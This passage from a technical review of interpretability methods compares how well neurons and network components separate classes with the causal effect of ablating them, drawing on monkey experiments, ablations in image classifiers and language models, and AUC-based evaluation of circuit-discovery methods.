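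Several controls suggested that the display alone did not produce the effect. The effect stayed the same when the monkey saw an identical pattern of dots on every trial, and it disappeared when the dots were outside the region where the neuron responded. More sensitive neurons tended to have higher choice probabilities (the correlation between choice probability and threshold was −0.33), but only in two of the four monkeys. The difference in firing appeared within about 50 milliseconds of the response and then stayed constant. The researchers took this as evidence that the neurons influenced the decision, because they expected any influence of the decision on the neurons to build up gradually.

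### Correlated noise and feedback

Choice probability can be well above 0.5 for a neuron that has no influence on the choice. Suppose the monkey's choice depends on whether an internal decision variable is above or below a criterion, both choices are equally common, and this variable and the neuron's firing are jointly normal with a correlation of ρ. Then

choice probability = 0.5 + (2/π) × arcsin(ρ / √2)

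A neuron with a choice probability of 0.55 has a correlation of 0.11 with the decision variable, so the two share about 1% of their variance. At a choice probability of 0.70, the correlation is 0.44 and the shared variance is 19%.

The formula is the same whatever causes the correlation. If neuron A alone determines the choice, and neuron B has no connection to the decision but its noise has a correlation of 0.2 with A's, then B has a choice probability of 0.59, higher than the MT average. Haefner and colleagues (2013) worked out the general case, in which the decision depends on a weighted sum of many neurons. A neuron's choice probability depends on its own weight and on its noise correlations with all the neurons that have weight in the sum. Researchers can't infer the weights from choice probabilities unless they also know the correlations.

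The other problem is that choice-related activity may reflect feedback from the decision. Nienborg and Cumming (2009) studied neurons in another visual area while monkeys judged depth in a noisy display. The display influenced the choice most early in the trial, so choice-related activity should have faded later if it only reflected the neurons' effect on the decision. It didn't fade, which suggests that some of it came from the decision or from the animal's expectations. This weakens the argument from timing in the MT data, because a constant difference in firing could combine a fading influence on the decision with growing feedback from it. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons* raises the same objection to causal readings of choice probability in two other areas.

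*Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* computes choice probability from local field potentials (slow voltages produced by many cells) before and after silencing nearby neurons. Any choice-related signal that remains after the silencing can't depend on those neurons' firing.

### Stimulating and silencing neurons

Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990) passed weak electric currents through small clusters of MT neurons while monkeys judged which way the dots were moving. This biased the monkeys' judgements towards the direction to which the stimulated neurons responded most strongly. The result shows that altering activity in MT alters the decision, which an AUC alone cannot show.

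A constant push, though, moves only the criterion. The review *Playing the electric light orchestra* describes a later experiment that also let monkeys opt out of the decision for a small, certain reward. Currents of 5 to 10 microamperes biased their choices without reducing their overall confidence. The effect resembled a steady change in the motion on the screen plus a little extra noise, and only the noise would lower d-prime.

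Researchers have to silence the neurons to find out what the monkeys lose without them. Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, silenced both areas in two monkeys performing the same motion task. They injected muscimol, a drug that stops neurons from firing, and used electrodes to check that the area was silenced. They estimated that each injection silenced a sphere about 2.5 millimetres in radius.

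| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with the drug | 6 | 21 |
| Fall in sensitivity | 68.5% | 3.7% (not significant) |

Sensitivity here is the slope of the psychometric function, which is roughly proportional to d-prime at a given motion strength. For an unbiased monkey with a d-prime of 2, a 68.5% fall would reduce accuracy from 84% to 62%, while a 3.7% fall would reduce it only to 83%. The area with the higher choice probability therefore had a much smaller separation loss.

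The MT result was specific to the silenced neurons. When the researchers moved the dots to a part of the visual field that the injection had not affected, the monkeys performed normally. The LIP injections did affect a different task. When monkeys were free to look at either of two remembered targets, they chose the one on the side opposite the injection about 9% less often. So LIP's null result on the motion task doesn't seem to come from a failed injection.

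The test statistic reported for LIP's null result implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly a 9% loss of sensitivity to a 2% gain. This rules out an effect close to the size of MT's, but not a small contribution. The comparison also isn't perfectly matched, because the silenced part of the visual field contained the dots in the MT experiments but one of the two eye-movement targets in the LIP experiments.

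### Replies to the LIP result

Katz and colleagues checked whether other areas had taken over for the silenced LIP, and found no sign that performance recovered within or across sessions. They also ran six sessions with both targets on the side served by the silenced LIP, to limit help from the other half of the brain, and again saw no clear change.

In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) suspected that the earlier injections had been too small. They mapped the relevant part of LIP in four monkeys and silenced about one and a half times as much tissue. All four monkeys then became biased against the target on the side opposite the injection. The bias faded over a few hundred trials and was nearly gone by 500, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it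 was also weaker in later sessions. Averaging over whole sessions could easily miss most of such an effect.

In sessions with a clear bias, the monkeys were at first right on about 60% of trials where the correct target was on the affected side, and on 80–100% of those where it was on the other side. If the second figure is taken as 90%, then

d-prime = z(0.60) − z(0.10) = 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53

and the criterion is 0.51 standard deviations from the midpoint. Without the bias, the same d-prime would give 78% correct instead of 75%, so overall accuracy would hardly have revealed it.

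The larger injections had no consistent effect on sensitivity. Jeurissen and colleagues point out that LIP in the other hemisphere was intact and also represents evidence for both answers, so one would mainly expect a bias. Their results are good evidence that LIP takes part in these decisions, but they don't show that the monkeys needed the silenced half to tell the two directions apart, so the mismatch between choice probability and separation loss remains.

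There is other evidence for compensation. The review *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* describes brain scans of monkeys with one LIP silenced. When the animals still chose a target on the affected side, several areas in both halves of the brain were more active than before. The brain can compensate even for suppression of MT. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018) used light to suppress MT neurons, and the resulting bias was only transient.

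Zhou and Freedman (2019) offer another reply in *Posterior Parietal Cortex Plays a Causal Role in Perceptual and Categorical Decisions*. They argue that the 2016 experiment tested whether LIP helps decide where to look, not whether it helps evaluate what the animal sees. Katz and colleagues had themselves noted that nobody had yet silenced the part of LIP that represents the location of the motion stimulus.

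Results in rodents are also mixed. Erlich, Brunton and colleagues (2015), in *Distinct effects of prefrontal and parietal cortex inactivations*, silenced two areas of the rat brain whose activity tracks accumulating evidence. Katz and colleagues cite the parietal result as matching their own, in that silencing an area with clear decision-related activity did not affect decisions. In mice, by contrast, *Multiple timescales of sensory-evidence accumulation across the dorsal cortex* reports that silencing different areas impairs the use of evidence over different stretches of time.

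The two parameters of signal detection theory may depend on different brain areas. Martinez-Trujillo and Gulli (2018), in *Dissecting Modulatory Effects of Visual Attention in Primate Lateral Prefrontal Cortex*, discuss experiments in which Luo and Maunsell used rewards to make monkeys change either their d-prime or their criterion in a change-detection task. The activity of neurons in V4, a visual area, changed with d-prime but not the criterion, while activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex changed with both. Other groups found that the superior colliculus, which is closer to the control of eye movements, mainly contributes to the criterion. The pattern is tentative because the tasks differed, but measuring only separation loss would underestimate the role of an area like the colliculus.

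### What changes when the brain is a network

The warning against reading a high AUC as causal also applies to artificial networks, whether the AUC is for the stimulus or for the choice. Several of the difficulties that motivate the warning are much smaller in these networks. A researcher can record every unit and ablate exactly one, whereas a drug used in a brain experiment might miss half of the relevant cells. The researcher also knows the connection weights and does not have to infer them from noise correlations.

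The monkeys improved over hundreds of trials and several days, presumably because their brains changed. A language model with fixed weights doesn't learn from having a head ablated, so its performance won't recover over successive sentences. It can compensate only within a single run, as the backup heads do, and the researcher can block that.

Feedback also mostly disappears, because later layers can't influence earlier ones while GPT-2 Small computes its next word. But once the model has written a word, that word becomes part of its input. A head that reads "Anna" after the model has chosen it could predict the choice perfectly without having contributed to it. Researchers who study long answers should therefore measure the component before the model writes its choice.

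Choice probability is hard to apply to a model component, because the component's score doesn't vary while the sentence stays fixed. Sampling the next word at random can make the model's choices differ, but the scores are still all tied, so the choice probability is exactly 0.5, even for a head that fully determines the odds. A researcher could instead compare "Anna" sentences that the model gets right with ones it gets wrong, but then the stimulus varies, and anything that makes some sentences harder, such as their length, can produce a difference in scores. Adding noise inside the network would make the scores vary for a fixed sentence, as in the monkey experiment, but a researcher willing to alter the activity can simply ablate the head.

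## Experiments in artificial networks that compare separation with causal effect

The monkey experiments tested whether the neurons that separate two stimuli best are also the ones the animal needs to tell them apart. Since 2018, researchers have tested the same thing in artificial networks, where they can remove one component exactly. Few computed d-prime or an AUC on both the component and the output. Most compared looser substitutes for activation separation and separation loss, and the result sometimes depended on which substitutes they chose.

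### Class-selective units in image classifiers

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested three networks: a small one that reads handwritten digits, an 11-layer one that sorts small photographs into the ten classes of a dataset called CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer one trained on the much larger ImageNet. A unit here is a single neuron or, in the two photograph networks, a feature map, which is one pattern detector applied across the whole image. For each unit, the researchers found the class with the highest average activity and calculated

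selectivity = (mean for that class − mean for the other classes) / (mean for that class + mean for the other classes)

The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. The researchers then set each unit's output to zero and measured how much the network's loss (its average error score) rose on test images from all classes.

The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095 in the digit network. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might harm a network, and that studying networks through such units could be misleading.

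Their index is neither d-prime nor an AUC, because it ignores the spread of the activity. A unit that responds to 1% of bedroom photographs and to nothing else has an index of 1, but its AUC is only 0.505. A unit that averages 10 on one class and 9 on every other, with a standard deviation of 0.1, has an index of 0.05 and a d-prime of 10. The researchers knew that the index was imperfect and repeated the analysis with mutual information, which does depend on how much the classes overlap. The results were similar, so the index alone doesn't explain the finding. (The "AUC" in their paper is something else, the area under a curve of accuracy against the number of units removed.)

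### The same ablation with damage counted by class

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) used the same index and almost the same ablation on two other networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, and measured accuracy on each class as well as overall. One unit in an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50%.

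For more than half of the units in this network's last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by more than 10%, although no removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1%. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less, but it reduced accuracy more on the class most affected.

Both results can hold at once because overall accuracy is an average over classes. Suppose removing unit A lowers accuracy on one of 365 classes by 23 points and leaves the others alone, while removing unit B lowers accuracy on every class by 0.2 points. Overall accuracy falls by 0.06 points without A and by 0.2 points without B, so removing B does about three times as much damage overall. But removing A does 115 times as much damage to the class it affects most. In a network full of units like these, selectivity would correlate negatively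 with the drop in overall accuracy and positively with the drop on the worst-affected class.

Selectivity is measured on one distinction, such as bedrooms against everything else. The corresponding output measure is how well the network still makes that distinction, whereas the loss over all classes mostly reflects other distinctions. Zhou and colleagues' outcome measure is therefore better for testing whether activation separation predicts how much separation is lost.

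One weakness is that accuracy on bedrooms is a hit rate, so it mixes discrimination with bias. Suppose the network correctly labels 60% of bedroom images and mislabels 0.1% of other images as bedrooms, which makes d-prime 3.34. If the hit rate falls to 45% and the false-alarm rate stays the same, d-prime drops to 2.96. But if the false-alarm rate also falls, to 0.026%, d-prime is still 3.34 and only the network's bias has changed. With 200 test images per class, the two false-alarm rates correspond to about 73 and 19 errors in 72,800 images, so the researchers could have told these cases apart by counting false alarms.

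The other weakness is that the worst of 365 classes will look bad by chance. If removing a unit randomly turned 5% of the answers in each class from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, the change in accuracy for a class of 200 images would have a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The largest drop among 365 classes would then average 6 or 7 points. Chance could explain some of the smaller drops, but not those of 23% or 50%. The damaged classes also usually matched what the unit responded to.

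Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a unit's selectivity for each class predicts which class's accuracy will drop most when the unit is ablated. They trained a classifier on units from three networks and tested it on units from two others. It predicted the right class for 38% of the units, compared with 0.3% for random guessing.

The training method may also explain part of the disagreement. Morcos and colleagues trained their photograph networks with batch normalisation, which rescales activity during training, and found that it made units less selective. When Zhou and colleagues added it to AlexNet, removing a single unit lowered accuracy on individual classes less than it did without batch normalisation.

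### What removing single units can't settle

*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units mattered for most classes, some mattered only for particular classes, and some didn't matter at all.

*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), by Leavitt and Morcos, argues that removing single units can mislead when several units carry the same information. It notes that removing many units together had suggested that selectivity is beneficial. It also cites Ukita (2018), who studied selectivity for edge orientation rather than for classes and found that removing more selective units did more damage.

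In their own experiment, Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the loss that let them raise or lower class selectivity while the network learned. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), networks did not need class-selective units, and learning them sometimes made performance worse. This is compatible with the result for the bed unit, because a network that has come to rely on such a unit performs worse without it, even if the same network could have learned to recognise bedrooms in another way. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) adds that selectivity seems to matter for learning during the first passes through the training data.

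### Detecting a concept and steering with it

Instead of removing a component, a researcher can steer a language model by adding a direction to its activity while it writes, then check whether the text changes as expected. Wu and colleagues' AxBench scores the same directions on both detecting a concept and steering the model toward it. The detection score is an AUC, and the steering score comes from a language model that grades whether the text contains the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently.

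The difference of means and the linear probe performed almost equally well on detection, but the probe was much worse at steering. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered better than any of the directions.

The earlier example of two correlated outputs suggests why two directions can detect equally well but steer differently. The classes differ only on the first output, but the best detector also subtracts 0.8 times the second output to cancel shared noise. Adding this detector's weights to the model's activity would therefore lower the second output, even though its average is the same in both classes. Adding the difference between the class means would change only the first output.

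*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) makes the same distinction for learned features. It gives each feature one score for how well it captures a pattern in the input and another for its effect on the output. Neither score is a d-prime or an AUC. Few features scored highly on both, and discarding those with little effect on the output improved steering two- to threefold. Someone who picks features by how well they respond to a concept is therefore likely to pick many that have little effect on the text.

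### Attention heads that can be read but not transplanted

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, compared several kinds of evidence on the same attention heads in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The tests used five kinds of short problem: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. Heads qualified if setting them to zero lowered the log-probability of the right answer on one kind of problem more than on the others.

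He then trained simple classifiers on the selected heads' activity. Classifiers that used five heads together identified the kind of problem with an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.93. For some single heads, he also reports how often a classifier identified the exact operation, such as "largest" or "smallest". These single-head accuracies can be compared with the damage from removing each head.

| Head | Problems | Operation identified | Fall in log-probability of the right answer |
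|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, layer 8, head 1 | Comparisons | 4% | 0.175 |
| Mistral, layer 17, head 25 | Clock times | 60% | 0.170 |
| Mistral, layer 15, head 0 | Digits | 84% | 0.150 |
| Llama, layer 28, head 19 | Digits | 92% | 0.177 |

The damage is almost the same in every row, whether the classifier identifies the operation nearly always or hardly ever. Guessing would be right about 20% of the time for comparisons, 50% for clock times and 25% for digits. However, Quirke chose only heads whose removal did damage, so these results can't show whether readable activity predicts damage across the whole model.

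His main test, which was stricter than ablation, was to copy a head's activity from an addition problem into a subtraction problem. If the head carries the instruction "add", this should push the model towards the sum. Clock times in Qwen looked ideal for this test. Removing five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, which divides its probability by 6.5. Restoring the most important head's activity on the problem text reversed 82% of the damage from removing that head.

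When Quirke copied this head's activity from an addition problem into a subtraction problem, the log-probability of the addition problem's answer rose by 1.209. Copying from a problem with the same operation as the target raised the corresponding score slightly more, by 1.338. The head therefore carried something about the source problem in general, and the operation made no visible difference. None of the other heads he tested transferred an operation cleanly either.

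A related test in Qwen used the direction that best separated addition from subtraction inside longer calculations. The two operations were easy to tell apart along this direction, but adding it produced the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 trials each way (95% confidence interval up to 10.9%). One way, the added activity had hardly any effect, so that half of the result is weaker.

Failures like these could also mean that the method doesn't work. To check, Quirke took prompts that left the task open and added a direction known to carry a task, and success rose from 26.7% to 80%. Adding the same direction never worked when the prompt explicitly named a different task. The transfer failures therefore don't rule out that the heads carry an operation, because the method may be too weak to override an explicit instruction. He also ran the full test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of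 model and problem type.

Quirke measured log-probabilities and changed answers, from which separation loss can't be calculated. Measuring this loss would not answer his question anyway, because a head can be essential for telling two problems apart without holding an instruction that works elsewhere.

### Removing sixteen heads from a jet classifier

Particle colliders produce narrow sprays of particles called jets, and physicists want to separate those that come from a top quark from the rest. In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) trained a small transformer to do this, and it reached an AUC of 0.979 on test jets. The transformer has 16 attention heads that process the particles, four in each of four layers, and they set each head to zero in turn.

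The study measured the effect of removing a single head by how much the average logit difference (the model's score for "top" minus its score for "ordinary") fell on top jets only. The largest falls were 1.49 for head 1 in the first layer and 1.47 for head 3 in the second. The study did not report an AUC after removing a single head.

These numbers aren't enough to tell whether removing a head reduces separation or shifts the criterion. Near the end of the intact network, the logit difference averages about +3.7 on top jets and −2.5 on ordinary ones, with an AUC of 0.973. Assuming both distributions are normal with equal spread, the AUC falls to about 0.93 if removing a head lowers the average on top jets by 1.49 and leaves ordinary jets unchanged. It stays at 0.973 if the average on ordinary jets also falls by 1.49. Running the same ablation on ordinary jets would show which of these happens.

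Rai and Ganguly also measured how differently each head behaves on the two classes. For every pair of particles, they calculated how much the pair contributes to a three-pronged structure, which is typical of top jets. They correlated this contribution with the head's attention to the pair, then subtracted the correlation in ordinary jets from the correlation in top jets. The table shows the result for the six heads they studied most closely. The effects of removing single heads follow from the totals that the paper gives for pairs of heads.

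| Head | Class difference in attention | Fall in logit difference on top jets |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, head 1 | −0.007 | 1.51 |
| Layer 2, head 3 | 0.134 | 1.50 |
| Layer 2, head 0 | 0.141 | 0.74 |
| Layer 1, head 2 | 0.214 | 0.73 |
| Layer 2, head 1 | −0.011 | 0.64 |
| Layer 4, head 3 | 0.186 | 0.54 |

The head with the largest effect attends to these pairs in nearly the same way in both classes. Rai and Ganguly suggest that it summarises the soft background radiation, against which later heads can recognise the hard structure. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.31, but six heads are far too few to establish a trend. Attention is only part of what a head does, so its output might separate the classes even when its attention does not.

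A linear probe on the particles' activity reached an AUC of 0.918 before any attention, 0.971 after the first layer and 0.977 after the fourth. The last three layers raised the probe's AUC by only 0.006, yet removing one head from the second layer has nearly the largest effect of all. This may partly be because later layers rearrange the class signal for the network's own final readout. When the researchers applied that readout to the output of the fourth layer, its AUC was 0.111, so it separated the jets fairly well but ranked them in the wrong order. After the next block of the network, the AUC was 0.973.

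The paper reports AUCs for the model's output when only some of the heads remain. The first-layer head with the largest effect gives 0.868 by itself, and the six heads together give 0.953, which Rai and Ganguly describe as 97.3% of the full model's AUC. However, chance performance gives an AUC of 0.5, so a circuit performing at chance would score 51% on this scale. Converted to d-prime, the values are 2.88 for the full model, 2.36 for the six heads and 1.58 for the single head, so the six heads keep 82% of the full model's separation.

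Rai and Ganguly's result for removing two heads from the same layer needs checking, because the code likely removed only one. Removing both heads often did less damage than removing one of them, and in all four such pairs, the damage matches the effect of removing just one of the two to within 0.001. For example, the two first-layer heads have effects of 1.51 and 0.73 separately, and 0.73 together. Rai and Ganguly take the smaller damage as a sign that the heads are redundant, but removing two redundant heads should do more damage than removing either one, because each can compensate for the loss of the other. If the tests with only some heads remaining used the same code, their AUCs may be wrong as well.

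In a smaller study, *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) examined a transformer that predicts numbers from tables of data, so there were no classes to separate. They measured how concentrated each head's attention was, using entropy, where low values mean narrow attention. Two heads in the first layer had the same entropy, 0.22. Removing one changed the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, the largest effect of any head on that task, while removing the other changed almost nothing.

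### Damage that isn't specific to the task

Removing a component can also cause a large loss because the model needs it for nearly everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this for six tasks in five language models, including the names task and addition. They selected each task's circuit with two methods that estimate the effect of patching every component without patching it. One uses gradients, and the other replaces the gradients with a relevance score that it passes back from layer to layer. Neither uses an index of activation separation. Their specificity gap is the fall in accuracy on a task when they set its whole circuit to zero, minus the average fall on the same task when they removed the other tasks' circuits.

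For circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks (the groups of neurons that alternate with attention), the gap was only 0.7 points of accuracy with one method and 5.4 with the other. For example, removing the addition circuit could harm the names task about as much as removing the names circuit. For circuits made of single neurons, the gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points.

The circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks overlapped heavily. In one Llama model, all six circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads attended mostly to the beginning-of-text token.

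The gap could also be near zero because removing either circuit damages the model so badly that accuracy falls to its minimum both times, even if one circuit matters more. Smaller ablations would reduce this problem. In one clear exception, removing the components found only in the addition circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks.

The neuron circuits were specific to their tasks but varied between examples. On average, only about 4% of the neurons selected for a single example belonged to the task's common circuit, compared with 78% to 89% for the larger components. The names task was an exception, because removing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. A researcher who wants a component that matters for only one task may therefore have to look at small parts and accept that different examples use different ones.

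### When separation predicted the effect

Only some of these experiments set a measure of a component's activity against the effect of changing it.

| Study | Measure of the activity | Measure of the effect | Did the first predict the second? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morcos and colleagues | Selectivity index, mutual information | Loss over all classes | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | Selectivity index | Accuracy on the class damaged most | Yes |
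| Wu and colleagues | AUC | Graded steering | Not for the linear probe |
| Quirke | Accuracy of a classifier | Transfer of an operation | No |
| Rai and Ganguly | Class difference in attention | Logit difference on top jets | No, among six heads |

Separation and causal effect agreed most clearly in the experiment where both concerned the same distinction. A unit that responds to beds helps the network recognise rooms with beds, but this effect is easy to miss in an average over hundreds of other places. The agreement may also depend on the kind of network, since these units were in the last convolutional layer of an image classifier, close to the decision.

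The failures have different causes. Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for one class but damage to all classes. The linear probe found a direction that worked well for reading the activity but poorly for changing it. Quirke required separation and also required the activity to work in a different problem. In the jet classifier, a head that responds the same way to both classes may supply the background that other heads depend on, much as the noise-cancelling head did in the constructed example.

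None of the five experiments computed a d-prime or AUC on each component's activity and then the same index on the model's output before and after removing that component. The jet classifier would suit this comparison because it has two classes, 16 heads and 50,000 test jets. The researcher would fit a probe to each head's output, record its AUC on fresh jets, and compare this with the fall in the model's d-prime when that head is removed. With 16 heads, the rank correlation would have to exceed about 0.5 to be significant at the 5% level, so only a fairly strong relationship would be detectable in a single network.

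## Scoring methods that decide which components belong to a circuit

GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and, by one count, almost 33,000 connections between its components. Testing them by hand is slow, so researchers have developed search methods that give every component or connection an importance score and keep those above a criterion. Researchers can also use d-prime and the AUC to evaluate such a method, with the circuit's true members as the signal class and the importance score as the decision variable.

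This requires a list of the circuit's true components. Researchers first took the list from published circuits and later built models around circuits they had chosen themselves.

### Published circuits as the answer key

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced a search method called ACDC in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It tests the connections, or edges, that carry one component's output into another. Working backwards from the model's output, ACDC replaces the value an edge carries with its value from a run on an altered input, then measures how much further the model's predictions move from the original ones. If the extra movement is below a threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. Higher thresholds keep fewer edges, so varying the threshold traces out a ROC curve.

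For the names task, the published circuit has 1,041 of the model's 32,923 edges, and ACDC reached an AUC of 0.87 against it. Subnetwork Probing, which is trained to find components it can switch off, reached 0.82, and a method that ranks components by gradients reached 0.79. But when the methods tracked the logit difference instead of the whole set of predictions, ACDC fell to 0.59 and the gradient method rose to 0.84. ACDC's results also depended on the type of ablation. On two toy models, it recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced values with zeros, but its AUCs were 0.68 and 0.20 when it used values from altered inputs.

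An AUC of 0.20 may not mean here, as it normally would, that the ranking is mostly backwards. ACDC produces a separate set of edges for each threshold rather than one ranking, which leaves gaps in the curve. Conmy and colleagues filled these gaps pessimistically, joining the points by moving right before moving up. With this method, random guessing that produced a single point, with true and false positive rates both at 0.5, would get an area of 0.25.

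A method can have a low AUC even when one of its runs selects no wrong edges, because the AUC covers every threshold, including ones that nobody would choose. In another task, GPT-2 Small has to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. One run of ACDC selected 68 edges, all of which were among the 262 in the published circuit, for a hit rate of 26% with no false alarms. Yet ACDC's AUC on this task, with the same measure of the model's performance, was only 0.46. If that run had been the only point on the curve, the area would have been 0.26.

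### Building a model around a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained small transformers to contain circuits they had specified, rather than using published circuits. They took a program with known steps and assigned each step to particular components. The training loss penalised the model when patching an assigned component did not have the same effect as changing that step in the program, or when patching any other component changed the output.

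They made 86 such models and compared five search methods on 16 of them. ACDC clearly beat Subnetwork Probing, although the two had looked about equally good when tested against published circuits. The effect size was 0.74, which is itself an AUC and gives the chance that a random result from ACDC is higher than one from Subnetwork Probing. ACDC did not differ significantly from a method that estimates the effect of patching from gradients averaged over several steps.

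These answer keys have problems of their own. The models are tiny and perform one task each. Gupta and colleagues found that the models had very small gradients, possibly because of how they were trained. This may have made some of the gradient methods perform worse. When they set components to zero instead of patching them, some components outside the circuit did affect the output, so circuit membership was well defined for patching but less so for zero ablation.

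Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, used one model of this kind, trained on the names task, and reported the AUC over its edges. For ordinary models, where nobody knows the true circuit, they measured how much of the model's behaviour a circuit preserves:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the average logit difference when every edge outside the circuit carries its value from an altered input, and "nothing" is a circuit with no edges. Both scores come from a plot of faithfulness against circuit size, computed at ten sizes from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. One score is the area under the curve. The other, the circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, so 0 is best.

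The area under the faithfulness curve and the circuit-model distance both summarize faithfulness across circuit sizes, and neither is a ROC area. The horizontal axis is circuit size instead of false-alarm rate, the calculation doesn't use a list of the circuit's true members, and 0.5 doesn't stand for chance. The area under the curve can exceed 1, because a circuit may do better than the full model if it leaves out components that hurt performance. Suppose faithfulness is 0.5 for circuits with up to a tenth of the edges, 1.2 from there to half, and 1 beyond that. The area under the curve is then 1.03, and the circuit-model distance, which is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, is 0.13. Small circuits are the easiest to interpret, but those with up to a tenth of the edges take up only a tenth of the axis.

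The table compares the two kinds of score for some of the methods. Attribution methods use gradients to estimate the effect of patching, while exact patching measures it one edge at a time.

| Method | AUC, known circuit | Circuit-model distance, GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of edges | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Edge attribution, single gradient | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Edge attribution, gradients averaged between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
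| Edge attribution, gradients averaged between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Node attribution, single gradient | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Exact patching has the best circuit-model distance and the worst AUC. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow. They also point out that it tests each edge separately, which may not predict what happens when many edges change together. Too few examples would pull the AUC towards 0.5, but not below it. The ranking may also have put edges with a negative effect at the bottom, so that a true edge that lowers the logit difference would rank below all the edges that have no effect.

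The method they recommend, which averages gradients between inputs, tied for sixth out of ten on AUC. This is weak evidence against it, because the AUC values come from a single artificial model, on which even random scoring gave an AUC 0.06 away from the 0.5 expected by chance.

### Twelve members among 144 heads

Under Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion M4*, anyone who presents a search method should report its AUC, the area under its precision-recall curve, the area that random guessing would give, and d-prime if a published circuit supplies the labels. The criterion is aimed at people who report only the heads their method found, but not how many heads outside the circuit it flagged. Precision, the share of flagged heads that are in the circuit, depends on how rare circuit heads are, unlike the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

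Suppose a circuit has 12 of the 144 heads, and a method scores them with an AUC of 0.9. If the scores are normal with equal spread in both classes, d-prime is √2 × z(0.9) = 1.81. A criterion halfway between the means gives a hit rate of 0.82 and a false-alarm rate of 0.18. The method therefore flags 9.8 members and 24.1 outsiders on average, and

precision = 9.8 / (9.8 + 24.1) = 0.29

Given one head from the circuit and one from outside it, the method scores the circuit head higher 90% of the time. Even so, seven in ten of the heads it flags don't belong to the circuit. A stricter criterion for flagging heads greatly reduces that share.

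| Outsiders flagged | Members flagged (of 12) | Outsiders flagged (of 132) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.6 | 1.3 | 0.73 |
| 5% | 6.8 | 6.6 | 0.51 |
| 18% (midpoint) | 9.8 | 24.1 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 11.6 | 66 | 0.15 |
| 82% | 12.0 | 108 | 0.10 |

According to the framework, precision at this base rate can be below 0.1 even when the AUC is 0.9. If the scores are normally distributed, this happens only when the method flags more than 80% of the heads outside the circuit. Picking heads at random would give a precision of 0.083, so a precision below 0.1 is at best slightly better than chance.

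The warning is correct for other distributions. Suppose 13 of the 132 outsiders score above all 12 members, and the other 119 score below them. Each member outscores 90% of the outsiders, so the AUC is still 0.9, but the 13 highest-scoring heads are all outsiders. If the researcher lowers the criterion to flag 25 heads, precision rises from 0 to 12/25 = 0.48.

This pattern could easily occur in a real model. A method that scores heads by how much damage removing them causes will give high scores to heads the model needs for almost everything, such as those Li and Subramani found in the circuits of all six of their tasks. If the answer key lists only heads specific to one task, these general-purpose heads will rank at the top even though they aren't in the key.

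### For and against the precision-recall area

The precision-recall curve plots precision against the hit rate, which machine-learning researchers call recall, as the criterion moves. A perfect ranking gives an area under the curve of 1. Random guessing gives an area of about the base rate, which is 0.083 for 12 heads out of 144 and 0.18 for the 26 heads in the names circuit.

*Criterion M4* prefers this area for small circuits, arguing, not quite accurately, that the AUC is insensitive to false-alarm rates when members are rare. The AUC depends on the false-alarm rate at every criterion, however rare members are, but it doesn't account for the number of false alarms relative to the number of hits.

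Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) make a better case in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. They argue that ROC plots can mislead when one class is rare, because readers misinterpret specificity, another name for the correct-rejection rate. In the table above, the method correctly rejects 95% of outsiders, yet half of the heads it flags are false positives. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives similar advice. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rules out the ROC area for its purpose of limiting the share of false positives among detections.

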